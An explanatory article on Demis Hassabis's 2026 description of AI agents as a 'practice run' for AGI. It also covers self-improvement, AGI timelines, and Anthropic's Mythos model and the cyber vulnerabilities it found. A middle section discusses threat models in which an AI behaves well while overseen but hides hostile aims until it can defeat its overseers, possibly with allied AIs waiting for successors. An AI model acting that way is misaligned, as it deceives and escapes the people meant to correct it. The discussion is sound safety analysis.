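# Demis Hassabis on AI agents as a practice run for AGI, and the limits of AI self-improvement in 2026

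## What did Hassabis say about agents and self-improvement in May 2026?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it, first as an independent company and later inside Google, until August 2026. In May 2026 he told the American news site Axios that the coming year of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, was "a little bit like a practice run". He also said that agents that write software were already giving AI companies a "soft" kind of self-improvement, and that a stronger kind would bring faster research and new risks. A week earlier, he had closed the main presentation at Google's annual developer conference by describing the present as the "foothills of the singularity".

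### Hassabis and his post

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, he recalled pitching DeepMind to puzzled investors with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By the first step he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Other laboratories define AGI differently, some by the economic value of the work a system can do. DeepMind became famous in 2016 when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its next large project was AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it.

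When he spoke to Axios, Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026 and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), a message he published with Hassabis. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. As Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai; nobody inherited the title of chief executive.

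Nolan said the move formalised a shift already under way from management towards AGI strategy and science. It came after Google had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and while its next flagship model was months late. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave a different reason, writing that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for "the big picture". On the same day Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. That aim is close to the "self-improvement" Hassabis had discussed in May.

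### Agents, harnesses and self-improvement

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes an instruction, decides on a first step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or an email account, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Google's Gemini Spark, which Pichai (2026) presented in *I/O 2026*, is a consumer agent that runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop.

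A coding agent does the same with software. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages, corrects the code and tests it again. Programming suits this approach because errors are usually easy to see and the agent can try again within seconds.

The model cannot do any of this alone, because it only produces text or other data. It needs a harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and that coordinates several agents when a job is too big for one. Google's harness is part of a product called Antigravity. At the conference, Google showed Antigravity 2.0 building an operating system on its own for less than $1,000. Semafor estimated that the job would once have taken teams of engineers months.

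Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI materially speeds up the development of its successors, each of which speeds it up further. In an invented example, a model helps its makers finish its successor in eight months instead of twelve. If the successor helps more, the model after that might take five. The process can also stall if each new generation is harder to build and the extra help does not make up for it. Some people use the term only when AI does the research alone, while others require only that AI make a large difference to the pace. Axios used the looser sense when it introduced the subject, describing "systems capable of materially accelerating their own development".

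### From the keynote to the interview

Google's I/O conference opened on Tuesday 19 May 2026. Hassabis spoke last in the keynote, after more than two hours of product announcements. Semafor quoted his closing line in the present tense, as "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In the fuller wording, which the software developer Manton Reece (2026) copied onto his blog the next day, Hassabis guessed that people will look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Just before that line, he said that AGI was "now on the horizon" and spoke of "enormous responsibility".

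"Singularity" usually means a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Listeners who know this meaning could have taken the line as an announcement that self-improvement had begun. Hassabis meant something looser. A few hours after the keynote, he told Semafor that, in his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in". At Stanford later that week, he said the singularity was the era around the arrival of AGI and the present was only the approach to it. The second definition fits "foothills" better. Neither definition includes machines that improve themselves, so the keynote line is poor evidence of what he thinks about self-improvement.

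On Wednesday 20 May, Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis on stage at the conference. The session, Google's *A new era of discovery*, was mainly about AI and science, but they also discussed agents. According to the news report *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026), Hassabis said he had been staying up late to build small video games with AI, work that would once have taken many months. He added, referring to the singularity, that with this year's agents "I think we can start feeling it now".

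The remarks about practice and self-improvement come from a separate conversation, which Axios published on 26 May as an article, Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, and as the first item in that day's newsletter, Axios' *AI+* (2026). Both versions consist of short quotations joined by the reporter's summary, without the questions. The quotations are the same in both, but some of the sentences between them differ, which helps distinguish Hassabis's words from the reporter's.

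### The practice run

Hassabis described "the agentic era in this next year" as "a little bit like a practice run". He was hedging and talking about a period of time, and the quotation doesn't include what the practice is for. Axios wrote more firmly in its headline that agents "are" a practice run "for AGI". Hassabis's quotation doesn't contain the words "for AGI", but they are probably a fair reading, because the conversation was about preparing for AGI, which he still expected around 2030 and thought possible in 2029.

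The article on the interview also uses the phrase "societal stress test", but in the reporter's voice, to describe how people should view the next wave of agents. The newsletter attributes the idea to Hassabis ("He said") without quoting him. He may well have said something similar. In a stress test, such as those regulators run on banks, an examiner puts a system under strain to find out where it breaks. A practice run is a rehearsal that helps participants do better when it counts, and it doesn't need an examiner. "Practice run", the phrase Hassabis is on record as using, is therefore milder and more hopeful.

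In the interview, Hassabis called Mythos "probably a good warning shot across the bow". The model, from the rival laboratory Anthropic, had caught governments and businesses unprepared.

### Coding agents and "soft self-improvement"

His second claim was about the present. "I think what we're seeing is soft self-improvement," he said, in the sense that "these coding agents are making engineers much more productive". Engineers at an AI company use a coding agent to write and test software, and some of that software helps build the next model, which powers a better coding agent. People choose the goals and direct the work throughout, so the AI improves its successor only indirectly, by helping the engineers who build it.

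Hassabis attached no number to "much more productive", and he did not say whether he meant Google's engineers or engineers in general. A week earlier, Pichai had given figures for a different quantity, the number of tokens (the small units of data that a model reads and writes) that Google's internal AI tools for developers processed each day. It was half a trillion in March and had passed three trillion by the conference. He said this use had created "a powerful feedback loop" that helped Google improve Gemini 3.5, the model its engineers were using, which is effectively soft self-improvement. But the sixfold rise in tokens measures how much the engineers used the tools, and the amount of work they finished may have grown by much less.

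### Recursive self-improvement

Hassabis told Axios that "all the leading labs are quite focused on" the stronger kind of self-improvement. He expected "clear gains in terms of speed of your research" and added that "there are also risks with that type of system". The interview does not cover what the risks are, how large the gains might be or when they might come.

Directly after these quotations, both versions state that systems are not yet getting better on their own but that the pace of development is clearly accelerating. Readers are most likely to mistake this sentence for Hassabis's, but it is Axios's wording, printed without quotation marks or attribution. It may summarise something he said, and it is consistent with his remark about "soft" self-improvement, but it doesn't justify quoting him as saying that AI progress is accelerating.

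The sentence also slightly changes the definition of recursive self-improvement. Axios had introduced it as AI *materially accelerating* its own development, but here it means AI getting better *on its own*. A company could meet the first definition without meeting the second. If coding agents let a laboratory's engineers build the next model in half the time, AI would be materially accelerating its own development, but engineers would still be involved throughout. Soft self-improvement could therefore be an early stage of recursive self-improvement under the looser definition, differing only in how much it speeds up the work, but not under the stricter one while people are still needed. Hassabis's use of "soft" suggests that he saw some line between soft and recursive self-improvement, though he did not say where it was.

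### A provocation at a product launch

Hassabis told Axios that wanting to create urgency was "partly why I use some of the terms I used", and that those terms "were a little bit provocative". According to Axios, he wanted to reach governments, economists and the broader public. He seems to have been particularly concerned about economists. He said his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough", and at Stanford he described being astounded by economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP.

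The admission most naturally covers "singularity", the word that had made the news. People inside Google had also weighed the wording ("We debated it back and forth," Hassabis told Semafor). He chose at least some of his phrases that week to make people pay attention, so they are poor measures of anything. The admission does not mean that he disbelieved what he said. At Stanford he defended the substance at length, arguing that society does not have long to prepare.

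Google was also selling agents. The theme of Pichai's keynote was an "agentic Gemini era", and most of it involved agents. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model tuned for coding and long tasks, along with Antigravity 2.0 for managing groups of agents, Gemini Spark for consumers, and agents that search the web in the background. Semafor's reporter mentioned the recurring talk that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently in harnesses. A chief executive in that position benefits if the public sees agents as the start of a new era.

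At Stanford, Hassabis acknowledged that the public may be detecting ulterior motives, such as raising money, in how AI leaders talk, and he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain". Google's commercial interest bears most on his claim that coding agents make engineers much more productive, since Google sells coding agents. It bears less on his warning about risks and his call in the same interview for faster work on safety. There he welcomed a possible executive order requiring tests of new models before release, which would delay Google's models as well as its competitors'.

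### Who is practising, and for what?

Hassabis did not say who would take part in the practice run, what they would practise, or how to tell whether it had gone well. Governments, whose attention he wanted, might practise testing models before release and responding when one turns out to be dangerous. Businesses that give agents access to their email and code might learn how much access is too much. Laboratories might practise supervising systems that work for hours without a person watching. At Stanford he also called on economists to plan for a world without scarcity and on philosophers to think about meaning and purpose. An economist working out how to share the gains from AGI and a company deciding whether an agent may delete files are practising different things, and one could succeed while the other failed.

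He also gave no standard for judging whether the practice run succeeded, which makes the comparison hard to prove wrong. If agents cause little trouble, the practice went well, and if they cause a lot, people have learned something in time. The second is roughly how he spoke of Mythos when he called the warning shot a "good" one. To make the idea testable, somebody would have to say beforehand what governments, companies or laboratories should be able to do by the end of the run that they could not do at the start. Hassabis specified only the length, "this next year", which puts the end at about May 2027.

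## In what sense could today's agents be a practice run for AGI?

When Hassabis called the coming year of agents a practice run, he offered a comparison and left the argument behind it unstated. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents raise weaker forms of the problems that AGI will raise.
2. Society can survive their failures.
3. Companies, governments and other institutions learn from those failures.
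4. The lessons still apply to much more capable systems.
5. Enough time remains to act on the lessons before AGI arrives.

The argument needs all five. A thorough inquiry into an agent's failure does little good if its findings apply only to weak systems, or if AGI arrives before anyone acts on them. Most of the published dispute is about whether the lessons will apply to more capable systems. Timing has become more pressing since May because Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

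### Smaller versions of the same problems

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sorts the possible failures of AI into three groups. People may misuse it, it may act against its users' intentions ("misalignment"), or it may change society faster than people can adjust. Agents already raise all of these problems in a milder form. A thief can have an agent search a network for weak passwords. An agent told to tidy a database can delete records its owner needed. A firm can give its junior employees' work to agents before anyone has worked out where the next senior employees will come from. Chatbots raise some of the same problems, but agents are better practice because they act by themselves, as AGI presumably would, while a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

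The resemblance will be closer if AGI arrives gradually, as Hassabis expects. In his stage interview with Mike Allen in May, he argued that AGI would come as a series of gradual upgrades rather than a single abrupt disruption (Blizine, 2026). If he is right, the agents of 2027 or 2028 will be closer to AGI than today's, and each year's problems should resemble the next year's.

Society has survived every agent failure so far, but AI failures have harmed some people. Mistakes in a rehearsal affect only those who agreed to take part, whereas companies release AI to paying customers, and its failures can also harm bystanders who never chose to use it. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that chatbots were still flattering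 their users in August 2025, months after well-known cases that had ended in psychosis and suicide. The people harmed in such cases are rarely those who benefit from the lesson.

People can also rehearse for AI failures without anyone getting hurt. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, suggests that AI companies share detailed failure scenarios with governments. Officials could then use them for tabletop exercises, in which the people who would manage an emergency talk through an imaginary one. But these exercises cover only the failures that somebody has thought of, so they miss the others that real users find.

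### Learning by release

OpenAI has made the fullest case for learning from real use. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and gaining experience with each, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained the reasoning with a two-by-two table. AGI could come soon or late, and the "takeoff" from there to far more powerful systems could be slow or fast. Altman thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff gives people more time to solve safety problems through experience. In his view, an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely because fewer spare computer chips will be available to fuel a sudden advance.

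By 2025 OpenAI had turned this into a general account of how its thinking had changed. It used to imagine AGI as a sudden leap. On that view, there is little to practise on beforehand, and a careful developer treats today's models as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. A company releases a model with safeguards, watches how people use and abuse it, corrects what goes wrong, and applies what it learns to the next model, while the public gets used to the technology. Scott Alexander, summarising the 2023 plan in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), added that people prepare better when they have "concrete AIs to think about".

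OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also foresees models too risky for general release. It might confine such a model to a restricted setting or to trusted users, or publish only the tools or technologies that the model develops.

Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, argued that this reasoning puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025) observed that the approach also suits OpenAI commercially. The argument may still be correct, but a company that earns money from every release has a reason to overrate what it learns from releasing. OpenAI's own example of holding a model back was based on the view it has since given up.

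A more basic objection is that continuous progress can still be fast. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), a researcher writing in a personal capacity pointed out that OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. A change that large could be smooth and still leave nobody time to adapt. Google DeepMind also expects no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow steadily, according to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of its 2025 paper on AGI safety. But if AI speeds up the research, effort grows faster, and the same summary warns of "very little calendar time to notice and react to issues". Gradual release therefore supports the practice-run argument only if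 progress is gradual when measured in months and years.

### Which lessons could carry over?

The lessons most likely to last are those that do not depend on how the AI thinks. A company that learns to give an agent access only to the files it needs limits the damage from a stupid agent and, to a degree, from a clever one. Once a software maker closes a security hole, it stays closed however capable the next attacker is, though a better attacker will find others. Courts that decide who pays when an agent ruins a customer's records will settle a question that would also arise with AGI, at least for harms small enough for a company to pay for. Releasing a system to a few trusted users first gives people a chance to find problems while few depend on it.

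Incident reporting may be the most transferable habit, because other industries have already shown how to do it. The hard part is deciding what counts as an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on biological research, where the US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill. In aviation, it can count as an incident when a crew member is too sick or injured to work. Both definitions include near misses, which are far more common than disasters and offer many of the same lessons.

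The paper proposes requiring AI companies to explain in writing why their systems pose no unacceptable risk to national security, and to report any event that weakens that case. For example, if a novice used a system to design and spread malware, the company would have to report it because it undermines the claim that the system is safe in that respect. The paper acknowledges that a company could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer claims. A year of agents would be a good time to find out whether companies do this, since the consequences are still limited.

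Other lessons may stop being useful as AI improves. Human oversight works when the overseer can tell good work from bad. A programmer who reviews an agent's code is practising a skill that loses its value once the code is too complicated for any person to judge. OpenAI wrote in 2023, in a passage that the MIRI response quotes, that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and concluded that its techniques at the time would not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

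Corrections to the AI itself may also be less durable than corrections to ordinary software. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot find the exact cause, and retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A software patch removes a known fault, but after retraining, the developer is unsure what was removed and whether the fault will return in a stronger model.

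### The first system that could win

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea of a practice run by distinguishing "Before" from "After". Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. After, a superintelligence could do both, so it must never want to. Engineers can test their methods and learn from failures only Before, but the methods have to work After, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

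Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a co-worker called Bob, whom somebody wants to make dictator of a country. To see whether Bob abuses power, his backers first make him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can throw him out at any time, so his conduct reveals little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI that expects its overseers to catch any misbehavior and retrain it has a reason to behave well, whatever it ultimately wants, but that reason disappears once it can defeat them. Researchers might try to trick an AI into believing that it could win, or to read its intentions from its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and that nobody will have tested the theory in the situation that matters.

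Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Barak sees no sharp line between Before and After, because AI has improved continuously and different skills reach superhuman levels at different times. In Barak's view, there will be many Bobs, each somewhat more capable than the last and given a more responsible job, from intern to manager to mayor of a real town. The disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly, at a stage when none could do anything else perfectly. Barak expects visible failures that grow in size well before a catastrophe, and therefore "more than one chance to get it right".

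Barak also considered that superintelligence might need a completely different approach from today's models. Lessons from current agents would then be less useful, but AGI would probably also be further off, since nobody has found that approach yet.

In the discussion under Barak's post, Yudkowsky replied that even if the move from Before to After is continuous, methods still have to work on both sides. Another participant made the point more precise by supposing that AIs can reliably hide hostile aims above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then catch and study deceptive systems below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also mislead them, because an AI that is bad at hiding could differ in important ways from one that is good at it.

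This seems to be the best reply for Yudkowsky and Soares's side, because it accepts Barak's view that progress is smooth and still produces a gap. Barak's best answer is that the model would need an unlikely character. It would have to care only about takeover and feel enough kinship with its successors to wait for them, and no earlier generation could reveal the plan. The participant who described X and Y suggested that allied AIs might be willing to wait like this.

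The main question is therefore whether AI learns to hide its aims long before it could win. A year of agents can give only ambiguous evidence about this. If overseers catch fewer deceptive agents as models improve, the models have become either more honest or better at hiding. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by training a model to conceal a known aim and testing whether colleagues can find it, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

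A reviewer in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer said it is still unknown how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Those open questions leave Barak's optimism unproven too. The practice-run argument is fairly strong for access rules, reporting and liability. For an AI that could defeat its overseers, practice may improve the methods, but it can't provide the decisive test of using them on such an AI.

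### Do warning shots lead to preparation?

A warning shot is an alarming but limited event that shows a larger danger in time to prepare for it. Hassabis used the phrase for Anthropic's Mythos. Barak's argument also relies on such events, since increasingly large failures are useful only if people respond to them. Barak admitted that people might instead "explain away" one failure after another and miss every chance to respond.

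History has examples of both outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the 1967 fire that killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 during a launch simulation. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and only one of NASA's seven later attempts at a Moon landing failed. American aviation investigators study every crash in similar detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as the opposite example. Nobody has established whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but they think the possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, that research continued largely without restriction.

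NASA and the aviation investigators could find out what had gone wrong, and they had the authority to change things afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies do not understand their models well enough to find out what went wrong. That is fair for a model that deceives its users, but less fair for many agent failures, where the cause is an excessive permission or a missing check that an engineer can find in the logs.

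*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an analysis that supports halting the development of more general AI, lists the conditions for such an event to work. The event must be likely and happen early enough to leave time for a response. It must be unexpected, and people must feel its effects suddenly. They must blame AI and turn against AI development as a result, and a suitable policy must be ready for governments to adopt. The analysis concludes that quite possibly no event will meet all these conditions.

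Cyberattacks show how a serious event can fail to alarm the public. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 reached only the company's billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline, Americans queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. People reacted much more to the disruption of their own lives than to the sophistication of the attack. If AI-assisted attacks increase a little each month, there may never be one that stands out, and the public may get used to them. The analysis calls this "frog boiling". It seems especially likely with agents, because they fail often and mostly in small ways.

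The analysis requires a backlash because its goal is to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Hassabis wants society to prepare for AGI. If an attack led companies to secure their networks with the help of AI, he could count it as a successful warning. By the analysis's standard, it would be a failure because development went on. Warning shots should therefore succeed more often by his standard. People may also draw the wrong lesson from warning shots. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with AI, after which the laboratories argue that they must hurry to build better AI for defence.

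### How many rounds are left?

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have shortened quickly. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years. In May he told Axios that he expected it around 2030, with 2029 possible. In the Stanford conversation, according to 澎湃新闻, he said three to five years. In October he told the Wall Street Journal Magazine that it was two to three years away, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

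Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cautions that other outlets reported longer estimates from early 2026, so it is uncertain exactly how his estimate changed, though it clearly became shorter. If "around 2030" means the middle of that year, Hassabis expected AGI in about 49 months when he spoke in May. In October, the middle of his range was 30 months away, so the time left for preparation had shrunk by about 19 months over a five-month period.

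Suppose one round of learning takes a year. In that time, agents go into use, something goes wrong, and people work out why and change a rule or a safeguard. The table shows the number of full rounds from late May 2026, and how many remain after the practice year ends in May 2027.

| Hassabis's forecast | Assumed arrival of AGI | Full rounds from May 2026 | Full rounds after the practice year |
|---|---|---|---|
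| May: around 2030 | Mid-2030 | 4 | 3 |
| May: 2029 possible | Mid-2029 | 3 | 2 |
| October: three years | October 2029 | 3 | 2 |
| October: two years | October 2028 | 2 | 1 |

The later October date leaves as many rounds as the date Hassabis described in May as merely possible. The earlier October date would give society one full round to apply the lessons of the practice year. A software company can fix a fault in days, so one round is plenty for patches and permissions. A legislature that starts from nothing will often need more than a year to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found governments underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years, roughly the period the October forecast leaves.

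The rounds also differ in how much happens in them. In the exchange with Yudkowsky's supporters, Barak used a rough trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete quadruples every year. On that trend, if agents could complete one-day tasks in May 2026, they would be able to complete four-day tasks by the end of the practice year and sixteen-day tasks a year later. If a rule took a year to write, it would apply to agents that could work alone for four times as long as the ones that prompted it.

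All of these counts depend on AGI having a recognisable date. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that humanity had entered the AGI era, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). By that standard, the practice run is already over. Hassabis's standard is stricter, but if AGI comes through gradual upgrades, as he describes, it will be hard to say when the practice run ends. Some of AGI's dangers could also arrive before AGI does, if a system becomes superhuman at hacking while it is still poor at other things.

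In October Hassabis also reportedly told a conference in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rose. Such an incident could be the clearest warning yet, but if it came at the end of that period, it would coincide with his earliest date for AGI and leave no round to apply the lesson. In the Wall Street Journal profile he nevertheless argued against regulating a technology before people understand it, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thinks the two statements are in tension. They are compatible if governments use the remaining rounds for measures that improve understanding, such as incident reporting and the pre-release tests he welcomed in May. If governments just wait for the technology to become clearer, they will learn little from those rounds.

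## What has the practice run shown so far?

By early December 2026, the year that Hassabis called a practice run was a little more than half over. In his May interview with Axios, he pointed to businesses, governments and economists as groups that needed to prepare. The fairest way to judge them is by what they now do differently, because they have yet to keep most of the many promises they made in 2026.

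Businesses have changed the most because they had real flaws to fix. The US government produced an executive order, an accord and a set of deadlines, nearly all voluntary for AI companies. It also once forced a model off the market. The complaint about economists is roughly half right.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder steal data or take over a machine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranks such models above "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. The skill came from the model's general ability to write code and reason, so any laboratory that builds a better coding agent should expect it to be better at hacking too.

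Within weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

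Other testers got similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

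### A head start for defenders

Mythos was a mild warning shot because its maker discovered the danger, announced it and restricted the model. This gave defenders time to prepare, which they would not have had in a real attack.

Anthropic used the time to give the model to organisations that maintain important software, in an effort called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, so Hassabis's own company was taking part when he called Mythos a warning. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

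On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected the head start to end within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 at the earliest), when many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

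The public got a version much sooner, from Anthropic itself. In the 2 June announcement, the company wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need. By 12 June it had released Fable 5, part of a line of models that gives ordinary customers Mythos-level ability but blocks or limits risky uses. By the autumn, the two lines differed only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with the Mythos version reserved for vetted organisations. The input price had also fallen, from $25 per million tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

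In April, Anthropic protected the public by withholding the model, but by the autumn it was relying on filters. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5, another model that Anthropic sells widely, scores 67.6% on a test of cybersecurity skill. That is higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to a small set of vetted organisations.

### More flaws found than fixed

On 22 May Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

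The slow part of security work had shifted from finding flaws to handling them, because people still had to confirm that each flaw was real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write a patch, the code that fixes it. Anthropic reported the numbers at each stage for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated as serious | 6,202 |
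| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Proved to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The stages don't overlap perfectly, because some maintainers asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them. But the drop at the last stage is still steep, since maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

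Timing explains part of the gap. By convention, maintainers have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of those periods had only just begun. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count misses their work. The rest came from overload. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repaired their own code were much quicker. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

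The backlog was still there in November. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), described the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Fixes made up about 4% of the total. The May and November counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw, so the fall from 14% is not a reliable trend, but neither figure is evidence that repairs were catching up.

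The same thing happened across the industry. By mid-November people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. The increase is less alarming than it looks, because most of these flaws would have existed even if nobody had found them, and defenders can repair the ones they know about. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but because the total doubled, attackers are still using about twice as many flaws.

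### The attacks of the autumn

For several months, defenders seemed to be making good use of their head start. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected AI to help attackers more in the short term. An attacker can tolerate an agent's mistakes, but a company that uses an agent to defend its network has to live with the consequences, and automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

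On 24 November the NCSC published a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

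None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and the agency said standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, thoroughness and low cost. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

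The autumn attacks looked quite different from the danger that Mythos had suggested in April. Anthropic had warned about a rare ability to find deep flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Project Glasswing gave the best tools to organisations that maintain critical software. The autumn attackers used cheaper models against organisations that had neglected basic security. If a hospital hasn't installed last year's updates, finding a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system won't help it until someone installs that patch too. The Record reported an earlier appeal by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, for all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that they would have to install quickly.

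"A marked rise" is also imprecise. The NCSC gave no figure, and the finding depends on organisations noticing and reporting attacks. Noisy agents are easier to notice, and more victims may have looked for signs of AI after months of warnings. The direction is still credible, because the agency had been saying since the spring what it expected to see but did not report a rise until the autumn.

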